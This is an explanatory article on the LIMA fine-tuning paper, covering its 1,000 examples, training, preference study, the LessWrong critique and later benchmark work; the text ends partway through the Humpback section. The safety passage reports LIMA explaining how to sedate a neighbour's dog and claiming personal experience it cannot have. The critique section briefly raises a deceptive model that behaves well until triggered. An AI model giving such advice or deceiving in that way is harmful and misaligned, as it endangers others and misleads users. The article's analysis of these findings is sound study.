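# LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023): the 1,000 training examples, the human preference study and what they show

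## The hypothesis, the 1,000 examples and the training of LIMA

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is a language model with 65 billion parameters that researchers at Meta AI and three universities described in May 2023. They took LLaMA, a model that Meta had published three months earlier, and trained it further on 1,000 prompts with a good response to each, without reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. People who compared LIMA with GPT-4 preferred LIMA's response, or saw no significant difference, on 43% of prompts. Zhou et al. (2023) concluded from results like this that a language model gets almost all its knowledge from its initial training on raw text, and that a little further data is enough to teach it to respond well. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

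### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pretrained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens. Most came from web crawls, and the rest came from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which supplied 2%.

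Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Asked to continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a later Meta model, named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about executive orders, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, also named Bush, but then gave his dates in office and stopped, as an assistant would.

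Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to get from one behaviour to the other. It keeps the next-token objective and changes the text: the model now trains on example prompts, each with the response it should give. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *T* tokens, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which falls as the model puts more probability on each successive token of the example response.

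Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's judgements of the model's own output. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from those rankings to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning trained it to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original fine-tuned model.

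In early 2023 the common view was that a good assistant needs either very large instruction datasets or human feedback at scale. Zhou and colleagues described the field as relying on instruction datasets with millions of examples and on feedback from millions of interactions with annotators. RLHF had more prestige because it was used to train ChatGPT, and Lambert recalls that it drew much of the interest in this area of training at the time. There was also evidence that RLHF helped, since contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to that of the purely supervised 175-billion-parameter version 73% of the time.

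The case for using many examples was weaker, and some published results already counted against it. Ouyang and colleagues had also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. On prompts from real customers, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the kind of task, because academic collections lean towards classification and short factual answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. LIMA goes much further, with a thirteenth as many demonstrations and no later training stages.

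### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues use "alignment" to mean training a base model to respond to users as a helpful assistant, though the word has wider meanings in AI safety. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining. What it learns from alignment is which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it responds to people.

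Pretraining text contains forum threads, news stories, source code, sales pages, encyclopedia entries and much else, and a base model can continue any of them. Helpful answers to questions are one part of that mixture, or one "subdistribution". If the hypothesis is right, the model can already produce such answers after pretraining, and alignment only has to make it do so consistently when a user writes to it.

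The authors infer from this that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, one can tune a pretrained model sufficiently "with a rather small set of examples". LIMA tests this corollary directly, so any conclusion about the hypothesis itself has to be inferred from the results.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the hypothesis uses "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" without defining them precisely. As a result, they argue, supporters have cited different kinds of evidence for it (few examples, few changed parameters, a well-made prompt), and critics have taken it to mean that performance on any task should stop improving after a little fine-tuning. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it,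 where the program may include training data and may call on a pretrained model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many hard tasks, a very short program is enough if it has access to the pretrained model. This version is clearer than the 2023 one, but it makes a different claim, since it no longer mentions format or style.

### Where the examples came from

Zhou and colleagues wanted widely varied prompts but responses in a similar style. They drew on six sources. The lengths below are averages in tokens, and the last column is derived by multiplying them by the number of examples.

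| Source | Examples | Prompt length | Response length | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (STEM) | 200 | 117 | 523 | 17% |
| Stack Exchange (other) | 200 | 119 | 530 | 17% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 48% |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 2% |
| Written by the authors (Group A) | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

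WikiHow supplies a fifth of the examples, but its articles are so long that, as the last column shows, they make up 364,600 of about 759,800 tokens (rounded to 750,000 in the paper). WikiHow accounts for 53% of the response tokens alone. If the loss gives every response token equal weight, as it normally does, more than half of what LIMA trained on was how-to articles. That is odd for a dataset meant to have diverse prompts, especially since a later experiment in the paper uses wikiHow as its example of homogeneous prompts.

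**Stack Exchange.** The network had 179 sites, each on one topic. The authors discarded five niche sites and divided the rest into 75 on science, technology and mathematics and 99 on other subjects, from cooking to travel. They sampled 200 questions from each group with a temperature of 3, which reduces the differences between large and small sites. In the usual form of this technique, the chance of drawing from a site is proportional to its size raised to the power 1/3, so a site with a thousand times as many questions as another comes up only ten times as often. Without some such correction, programming questions would have crowded out the others.

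Within each site they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. Automatic filters removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The researchers also removed links, images and web formatting, except for lists and code blocks. The prompt is the question's title in some examples and its longer description in others, which is slightly at odds with the rule about self-contained titles. Descriptions were probably common, since the average prompt was nearly 120 tokens long.

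LLaMA's pretraining data already contained many questions followed by well-regarded answers. Touvron and colleagues had included the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, with the answers to each question sorted from highest to lowest score. This data made up 2% of the 1.4 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 28 billion tokens, compared with roughly 258,000 in LIMA's own training set. This fits the hypothesis, since the model could have learned the format during pretraining. It also means that LIMA's success is partly due to one particular pretraining mixture.

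LIMA's training set includes 200 articles from wikiHow, a closely moderated site with about 240,000 articles, whose quality the researchers judged to be almost uniformly high. They chose each article by picking one of 19 categories at random and then an article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the body as the response. Where an article began with "This article", they changed the phrase to "The following answer", and they removed links, images and certain sections.

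Jokes and sarcasm often win votes on Reddit, so votes are a poor guide to helpfulness. The authors therefore chose 150 examples by hand from the most upvoted posts in r/WritingPrompts, where users post story premises and others write the stories. The examples include love poems and short science fiction.

**Super-NaturalInstructions** is a large academic collection of language tasks with written instructions. The authors selected 50 text-generation tasks, such as summarising, paraphrasing and changing the style of a passage, took one random example from each and lightly edited some of them. They conceded that real users ask for other things, but their intuition was that the examples would add variety and perhaps robustness.

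**The authors' own examples.** The authors drew prompts from their own interests and those of their friends, and kept the responses to one tone. Many responses acknowledge the question before answering it. When asked for an email inviting friends to join a book club, the response opens "Here is an example email invitation for a book club:" and then gives a subject line, a short cheerful message and bracketed blanks for names and dates. A request for one interesting fact about geography gets a similar opening line and a bulleted list of several facts, on Bhutan, the unclaimed territory of Bir Tawil and antipodes. Preliminary experiments suggested that the consistent format improved performance. The authors guessed that restating the task helps the model in the same way as a prompt to think step by step, but they report no test of this.

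Thirteen of the training prompts are toxic or malicious to some degree. The authors wrote responses to these prompts that partly or fully refuse and explain why.

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues say they wrote 250 examples manually, but 50 of those were sampled from Super-NaturalInstructions and touched up. They wrote the other 200 from scratch, and these make up about a tenth of the dataset by tokens. The uniform assistant style is therefore strict in that tenth and much looser elsewhere. An encyclopedic how-to article, a forum answer on infima and a short story have little in common except that they are competent and mostly free of chatter.

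### Development and test prompts

Two groups of authors wrote 250 prompts each. Group A's prompts supplied the 200 training prompts above and a development set of 50, which the authors used to judge the model while they were still making choices about it. Group B's prompts went into the test set. The authors removed some problematic ones, leaving 230, and added 70 questions from r/AskReddit for a total of 300. They took only the questions from that forum because its top answers are not reliable. Neither set has reference answers, so someone has to read the responses to score them.

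The division into groups was an imperfect guard against leakage. If the same people write the training and test prompts, a model may look better than it is because it was trained on near-copies of the test prompts. In a footnote, Zhou and colleagues report "significant contact between the groups before the annotation process" and say that the resulting "shared priors" are visible in the data. More than three quarters of the test prompts come from Group B, so most of the evaluation measures LIMA on requests from people who knew the writers of the training prompts and shared some of their ideas about what to ask an assistant. Nothing suggests that test prompts were copied into training. More likely, the test was somewhat easier for LIMA than strangers' prompts would have been, though the size of that effect is unknown.

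GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA* is publicly available on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and contains 1,030 training items and the 300 test prompts. The extra 30 training items correspond to dialogues that the authors added for a later experiment. The licence is CC BY-NC-SA, which rules out commercial use, or the original source's licence where that is stricter. The training split takes up about 2.9 megabytes. In the terms of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the combined size of that file and a short training script is an upper bound on the information needed to make LLaMA 65B perform as LIMA does.

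### The training recipe

The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning with two departures. It lasted 15 epochs, an epoch being one pass through all the examples. Each batch held 32 examples, which gives about 31 updates of the model's parameters per epoch and about 470 in all. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, began at 1e-5 with no warm-up and fell linearly to 1e-6. Touvron and colleagues had ended the pretraining of LLaMA 65B at a learning rate of about 1.5e-5, slightly above where fine-tuning began. The optimiser was AdamW, with the same momentum settings (0.9 and 0.95) and weight decay (0.1) as in pretraining.

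The authors trimmed any text longer than 2,048 tokens to that length. The wikiHow articles averaged more than 1,800 tokens, so a fair number of them probably lost their endings.

One departure was a new end-of-turn token, which Zhou and colleagues placed after every utterance by the user or assistant. Base models already have a token that marks the end of a text. The new token stops generation in the same way, but without whatever associations the old one gained in pretraining.

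The other is residual dropout. Dropout sets a random fraction of the values inside a network to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples. Memorisation is an obvious danger with 15 passes over only 1,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues had applied dropout to the residual connections, the paths that carry information past each layer, at a rate of 0.2. For LIMA the rate rises steadily from zero at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top.

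### Why the authors picked checkpoints by hand

A training run saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at successive stages, and researchers usually choose which to keep by measuring perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually follows. When perplexity on held-out text starts to rise, researchers usually conclude that the model is overfitting and stop training.

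Zhou and colleagues found that this criterion was misleading. They measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT grade the model's responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. As training went on, perplexity got worse but the grades improved. The same trend appeared with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data. The gain in quality is small, however. In their plot, the average grade moves between about 3.9 and 4.2, while perplexity rises from roughly 6 to 10. The results firmly show that the rise in perplexity did no visible harm. The evidence that the responses kept improving is weaker, because it consists of a few tenths of a point in grades given by a language model rather than a person.

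InstructGPT had set a better-supported precedent. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 epochs. Validation loss got worse after the first, but further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

Later experiments have found the same split between validation loss and performance under more controlled conditions. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked-out solutions, keeping the number of updates fixed and varying the number of different examples. Olmo3-7B, an open model, averaged 39% on three hard benchmarks in mathematics and science after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, and 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Validation loss rose substantially with repetition while accuracy went up. Part of the gain arose because models that had seen the data only once often failed to finish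 their reasoning and so never gave an answer.

Their measurements also suggest how the two numbers can diverge. With repetition, the model grew more confident in its own phrasing, which differed from the wording of the held-out solutions. Perplexity measures how improbable one particular reference text is under the model, so a confident model that would have phrased a good answer differently scores badly.

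Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, trained a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, for an extreme 260 epochs on 2,000 examples. Held-out perplexity rose sharply, but when the model always chose its most probable next token, its text became more varied. The ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and repeated phrases became much rarer. Added confidence alone cannot explain this, because the ratio stayed at 0.40 when Li and colleagues sharpened the original model's probabilities to the same level of confidence. The long training had changed the most probable token in 43% of cases. More varied text is not necessarily more helpful, and LIMA's training was far milder, so this result parallels the LIMA finding but does not establish its cause.

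Because they were not using perplexity and had no reference answers for the 50 development prompts, Zhou and colleagues read the model's responses to those prompts and chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. The version of LIMA that people later evaluated had therefore been trained on each example five to ten times, without the last third of the planned run. Choosing the checkpoint by hand also added human judgement that the figure of 1,000 examples doesn't include. The prompts used for that choice came from Group A, the same people who had written the training prompts.

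## What the human preference study measured and found

Zhou and colleagues' main test compared their chosen LIMA checkpoint with five other systems. They generated one response from each of the six to each of 300 test prompts, most of them written by Group B. Crowd workers saw a prompt with LIMA's response and one other system's, and said which response was significantly better or that neither was.

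The instructions asked workers to imagine that they had a "super-intelligent AI assistant" and needed help with the question themselves. They could decide whether to check a response's facts or go by how it read.

Each response was a single random sample, generated at a temperature of 0.7 with a penalty on repeated tokens, so the results describe what a user gets by asking once. Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample from LIMA can often be weak, and that LIMA is less robust than commercial products.

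### The five rivals

Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca 65B shares its base model. Zhou and colleagues made Alpaca 65B themselves by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. The responses in that dataset came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) note in *LIMIT*. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF, is also the second model in the comparison, under the name DaVinci003.

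The other three were commercial assistants. Google's Bard was built on its PaLM model. The authors describe Anthropic's Claude as a 52-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies judgements that people would otherwise give. OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with RLHF and was then considered the best model available. The authors collected all the rivals' responses in April 2023. The companies have since replaced those versions, so the results compare LIMA only with assistants from that time.

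The choice of comparison models limits what a win or loss can show. Alpaca 65B has the same base model as LIMA and different fine-tuning data, but the other four models differ from LIMA in nearly every respect. If LIMA beats DaVinci003, the reason might be that 1,000 good examples can replace RLHF, or that LLaMA 65B was a better starting point than OpenAI's base model. A version of LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF would have separated these explanations, but the study did not include one. Ouyang and colleagues did hold the base model fixed when they built InstructGPT, and the RLHF version won clearly.

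Even the comparison with Alpaca changes more than the number of examples. People wrote almost all of LIMA's training responses, while a model wrote Alpaca's, and the two sets also differ in style and subject. LIMA's win shows that its 1,000 examples were better training data than Alpaca's 52,000, which is a narrower claim than the "less is more" in the paper's title.

### Wins, ties and losses

The table shows LIMA's results as percentages of the 300 prompts, first with people judging and then with GPT-4 judging the same pairs under the same instructions. LIMA's share of decided comparisons is its wins divided by its wins plus losses.

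| Rival | People: win / tie / loss | LIMA's share of decided | GPT-4 as judge: win / tie / loss | LIMA's share of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 67% | 64 / 19 / 17 | 79% |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 56% | 54 / 23 / 23 | 70% |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 44% | 27 / 26 / 47 | 36% |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 31% | 14 / 23 / 63 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 24% | 19 / 15 / 66 | 22% |

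The paper's abstract correctly reports that people judged LIMA's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, made up of 18% wins and 25% ties. By the same measure, GPT-4's rate against LIMA is 82%. The two rates add up to more than 100% because both include the ties. With ties excluded, people chose LIMA over GPT-4 about one time in four. The rates for LIMA and Bard also both include ties, with LIMA at 58% and Bard at 67%.

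Two of the five gaps are small enough to be luck. A sign test shows this. It drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin, tossed once for each decided comparison, would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Against DaVinci003, LIMA won about 132 prompts and lost about 105, so

$$p = 2\sum_{k=132}^{237}\binom{237}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{237} \approx 0.09$$

This assumes one independent judgement per prompt. LIMA would have needed about 135 wins out of the 237 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. For Bard, with about 99 wins for LIMA and 126 losses, *p* is about 0.08. Rounding in the published percentages is too small to bring either *p*-value below 0.05. The other three gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance, with *p* well below 0.001 in each case.

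The claim that LIMA "outperforms" DaVinci003 is stronger than the human judgements support. Excluding ties, they are compatible with a true win rate for LIMA of anywhere from about 49% to 62%, which ranges from a virtual tie to a comfortable lead. LIMA's loss to Bard is also uncertain, so LIMA may not be worse than Bard. The judgements do establish that, on this set of prompts, LIMA was better than Alpaca 65B and worse than Claude and GPT-4.

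### How far the judges agreed

To check that workers were not answering at random, Zhou and colleagues had several annotators judge the same 50 pairs and calculated their tie-discounted agreement. Two annotators score one point when they give the same answer, half a point when only one of them calls a tie, and nothing when they pick opposite winners. Agreement was 82% among crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and authors, and 78% among authors. GPT-4's agreement was 78% with crowd workers and 79% with authors.

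The half points make agreement look higher than it is. Two people choosing at random among the three answers would average 56%, so a score of about 80% is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is respectable for a question of taste. The differences between the scores mean little, because with 50 pairs, the gap between 78% and 82% is only two points out of 50.

Zhou et al. concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with human annotators, and this was true of its judgements on individual pairs of responses. Its overall results differed from people's, however, because random disagreements tend to cancel out over 300 prompts while any consistent leaning builds up. GPT-4 put LIMA 31 percentage points ahead of DaVinci003, where people had put it 9 ahead, so a reader who saw only GPT-4's results would think LIMA had decisively beaten an RLHF model. GPT-4 also widened the other four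 gaps, though the winners stayed the same. It did not especially favour its own responses, as the gap between LIMA and GPT-4 grew by 8 points, the smallest increase among the three commercial assistants.

### Absolute grades and the safety check

LIMA was compared against a high standard, since some of the other models were products that their makers may have tuned on millions of real requests. Zhou et al. therefore also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them to another model's. They rated 50% excellent and 38% a pass, meaning that the response met the requirements of the prompt. The remaining 12%, six responses, failed.

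For 43 of those 50 prompts, the training set contained examples in a similar format, such as another request for advice or another letter. To test LIMA on more unfamiliar prompts, Zhou et al. added 13 to the remaining seven. Of the 20 responses, 45% were excellent, 35% passed and 20% failed. One prompt was a request for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin about a Californian power company, and LIMA produced a plausible one. Another was a request to order a pizza. LIMA's response included a placeholder instead of a link, instructions for ordering, and a statement that it could not place the order itself.

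Zhou et al. took this as a sign that LIMA generalises well, but the sample is too small to tell, since four failures in 20 would fit a true failure rate of 6% or 40%. The graders also knew they were reading LIMA's responses, and they did not grade any rival model's responses in the same way. Still, the results count against the idea that LIMA could only imitate formats in its 1,000 examples. Stand-up comedy was absent from the fine-tuning examples, but pretraining on a large web crawl would have included plenty of it, so the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis would predict that LIMA could write it.

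The safety check was smaller still, covering the 30 test prompts that were sensitive in some way. LIMA, which had trained on only 13 refusals, responded safely to 24 of the 30 (80%). Four of its six unsafe responses were to the ten prompts with malicious intent.

LIMA did better when the harm was explicit. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but when a user proposed slipping something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it replied "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before" and explained how to give it. A language model has no such experience, and the sentence reads like a forum post. The authors had filtered first-person answers out of their Stack Exchange data, so LIMA apparently picked up some of this style in pretraining. They did not train a version without the 13 refusals, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed.

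### The critique on LessWrong

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the paper "straightforwardly misleading" and objects to how its abstract counts ties. The word "equivalent" in the abstract sounds as if workers judged two responses equally good, when they had only declined to call either significantly better.

The post's author estimated LIMA's share without ties at 64% against Alpaca, 54% against DaVinci003, 45% against Bard, 34% against Claude and 29% against GPT-4. These figures differ from the shares in the table because they come from a model, which assumes that the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve and that people call a tie when that strength is close to zero. The estimate is the part of the curve on LIMA's side of zero, so it splits the ties by which way people were presumably leaning. LIMA loses clearly to GPT-4 by either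 method. The complaint is a fair criticism of the abstract but less so of the paper, which reports wins, ties and losses separately.

The post's author also faults the paper for running no standard benchmarks, arguing that users care whether a chatbot's code works or whether it could pass a law exam, and that preference on 300 prompts is a poor proxy for that. One commenter guessed that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into training data or be badly written. Another pointed out that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, measures capability, which alignment training is unlikely to improve. The post's author agreed that MMLU is not an alignment test and had meant it as an example of using the standard test for whatever one wants to measure.

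If fine-tuning barely affects knowledge, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, then LIMA should score about as well on a knowledge test as any other fine-tuned version of LLaMA 65B. A knowledge benchmark would have tested this much more directly than the preference study could.

The post's author also argues that RLHF exists to make harmful or false output rarer, which a preference study can fail to measure. A chatbot that was slightly better on most prompts but abused its user on a tenth of them could still win. LIMA responded safely to 80% of the sensitive prompts, but that figure is hard to interpret because LIMA's authors wrote most of the test prompts themselves and did not check the rivals' safety. This is the best point in the post, and the omission is odder than the post suggests. The 30 sensitive prompts were among the 300 test prompts, so LIMA's authors already had every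 rival's responses to them and only needed to grade those responses for safety.

The post ends with a theoretical argument that its author calls idiosyncratic. A small set of good examples is consistent with a helpful character, but also with a deceptive one that behaves well until something triggers it, so fine-tuning on the examples cannot rule out the deceptive character. A commenter replied that the hypothesis never promised to eliminate bad responses. Much of this dispute comes from different senses of "alignment", since a model can respond well to most ordinary requests and still be quite unsafe when someone is determined to misuse it.

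Another commenter thought the critique was overstated because GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available, and models with similar resources would have been a fairer comparison. The commenter is right about how impressive LIMA was as an engineering result, but this doesn't support the inference about training methods. For that inference, whether the models share the same base model matters more than how strong the opponent is.

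### What benchmarks added

Jha and colleagues at MosaicML ran the benchmarks later in 2023. They fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on a much larger "Instruct" dataset of mostly short, trivia-like questions and answers. They then had GPT-4 judge pairs of responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts, and measured the models' accuracy on a suite of 34 benchmarks.

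GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained model 54.7% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 60.7% at 30 billion, but that model scored lower on the benchmarks. In the table below, 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score. The average covers five categories, two of which are shown.

| Model | Average | World knowledge | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B, base | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.380 |
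| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 0.341 | 0.373 | 0.372 |
| Instruct, 59,300 examples | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.434 |
| MPT-30B, base | 0.429 | 0.491 | 0.484 |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 0.439 | 0.510 | 0.456 |
| Instruct, random 1,000 examples | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.582 |
| Instruct, 56,200 examples | 0.461 | 0.487 | 0.602 |

At 30 billion parameters, the LIMA-trained model scores lower overall only because of reading comprehension. It is slightly ahead on the other four categories combined and has the best score for world knowledge, so the results don't clearly support the LessWrong post's claim that the judge prefers the model that knows less. The larger Instruct dataset contained many examples made of a long passage followed by questions about it, which is also the form of the reading tests. LIMA's data had few such examples, and training on it left the model a bit worse at reading comprehension than the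 base model.

A model trained on a random 1,000 of the Instruct examples did as well on the benchmarks as one trained on all 56,200, so a small dataset was enough here too, provided that it resembled the test. But GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained model to the one trained on 1,000 Instruct examples 79.5% of the time. Jha and colleagues then trained a model on those 1,000 examples and LIMA's together. It averaged 0.452 on the benchmarks, and GPT-4 preferred it to the model trained on LIMA alone 46.7% of the time, which is close to even. They did not repeat their training runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

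LIMA's test prompts probably favoured LIMA's training data to some extent, but GPT-4 also preferred the LIMA-trained models on 300 prompts from the Instruct test set. When Jha and colleagues read the responses, they noticed that the LIMA-trained models wrote longer responses and tended to use bullet points. They acknowledged that GPT-4 may simply favour that style, but they did not measure how much of the preference it explained.

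### Style and length as influences on judges

Length can sway human experts as well. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare pairs of AI-written legal documents, one of which the researchers had designed to be better. The lawyers preferred the better document 70.3% of the time. It was almost always the longer one, so the researchers generated versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones. When 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs, they preferred the better document only 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues caution that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so some of the drop could reflect a real change in quality.

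Ordinary users show a milder pattern. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. After they adjusted for the competing models and other features of the text, a response with one standard deviation more bold type than its opponent had 11% higher odds of winning. A response with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 17% higher odds. An 11% rise in the odds would shift an even contest to about 53 to 47. This is a small effect, but LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 was also small.

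These are associations, and good answers may also tend to be well laid out. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the rankings for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more, but the new order did not match capability benchmarks any better than the old one. Presentation might be part of what makes an answer good, in which case adjusting for it also removes some information about quality.

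Model judges can be swayed more by presentation than people are. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as constant as they could. The models chose the version with more list-like structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features tested, which also included jargon, vagueness and flattery, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. In a sample of the data used to train some of these models, human annotators also favored structure, picking the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

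Length bias varies between models, which makes it hard to correct for. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length biases in every reward model tested. Some newer models had overcorrected and preferred short wrong answers to longer right ones.

Zhou and colleagues did not report how long the competing responses were or compare responses of similar length, so we can't tell how much of LIMA's result came from its style. Its training data would have encouraged long, orderly answers. Zhou and colleagues themselves argue that fine-tuning teaches style, and preference judgments reflect style as well as substance. LIMA's clear win over Alpaca 65B is therefore good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a model to answer in a way people like, but much weaker evidence that its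 answers were correct.

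## Quality, diversity and quantity of the training data

LIMA's 1,000 training examples produced a better assistant than Alpaca's 52,000, but the two datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran three ablations, experiments that each changed one property of the training data. They concluded that better responses and more varied prompts improve the model, while more examples might not.

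### The three ablations and their grading

These experiments use narrow definitions of all three properties. Quality means whether the Stack Exchange examples passed the filters used for LIMA's training set. Diversity means the range of prompts, and is tested by comparing Stack Exchange, which has a wide range of questions, with wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. Quantity means the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples.

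Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on each dataset, using the same settings throughout. They had found that this smaller model could learn from 1,000 examples but that training was more stable with at least 2,000, so they used at least 2,000 in every ablation. The ablations therefore do not test whether 1,000 examples are enough, though the extra stability is itself a benefit of more data.

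Each model wrote five responses to every test prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| Training data (2,000 examples) | Prompts | Responses | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | varied | high quality | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | all "how to" | high quality | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | varied | mixed | 3.33 |

To test the effect of quantity, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly doubled the filtered Stack Exchange data, from 2,000 examples to 32,000. The average grade stayed roughly flat.

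The grades depend heavily on the instructions given to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A response earns a 3 if it is relevant, clear and complete, though it may lack detail. A 4 is detailed but somewhat repetitive, and a 5 is also insightful but poorly organised. For a 6, the response must be easy to follow "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". Read literally, this excludes excellent answers written in plain paragraphs. None of the grade descriptions mentions factual accuracy, so a neatly bulleted answer with a factual mistake could still get a 6.

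### What else changed in each comparison

Besides selecting answers that were popular with voters, the quality filter set a minimum length of 1,200 characters and excluded answers in the first person, so the filtered examples were also longer and more impersonal. Detail is the main difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4, so a model that had only learned to write longer answers might have gained much of the half point. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by applying the vote threshold and the length limits separately. Their result shows that the filters work in combination, but not that the expertise of the answers caused the improvement.

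LIMA acknowledges that the diversity comparison has a similar problem, because Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than the variety of their prompts. In LIMA's training set, the wikiHow responses are all how-to articles and are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones. A model trained only on such articles might handle a request for a story or an email badly because it has seen only one response format, even if the prompts were varied. The grading should have favored the wikiHow model, since its training data was full of numbered steps, but it still scored a third of a point lower. The rubric is therefore a less likely explanation for the diversity result than for the quality result, though the diversity result supports variety in general rather than variety of prompts in particular.

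The flat quantity curve is the most surprising of the three results and the easiest to read too much into. All the examples came from one network of sites, so the larger datasets mostly added more of the same kinds of question. The paper's introduction reports "vastly diminishing returns" from adding data without also adding prompt diversity, but no experiment increased both. Quality may also have slipped as the datasets grew. LIMA's sampling procedure takes the highest-scoring questions on each site first, so if this experiment used the same procedure, the 32,000 examples would have included much lower-ranked questions than the 2,000. A small loss from lower quality could then have cancelled a small gain from size.

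### Humpback: more data that did help

Three months after LIMA, a Meta team that included five of its authors published evidence that more data can help. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) described a model called Humpback and a way to make training examples from web pages. The team started with 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. They trained one LLaMA model on these to predict the prompt from the response, then used it to write a prompt for each of 502,000 web passages. A second model, trained on the same examples to predict the response from the prompt, rated every pair out of 5. The team kept the best pairs, retrained the rating model on them and repeated the selection. About 42,000 pairs passed the strictest threshold.

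They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on datasets of increasing size and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with those of text-davinci-003. The win rate rose steadily with dataset size when the pairs were selected, but did not improve when they were unselected. The unselected responses were slightly longer on average (1,722 characters) than those that passed the strictest threshold (1,663), so length does not explain the difference.

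To compare datasets, Li and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each:

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

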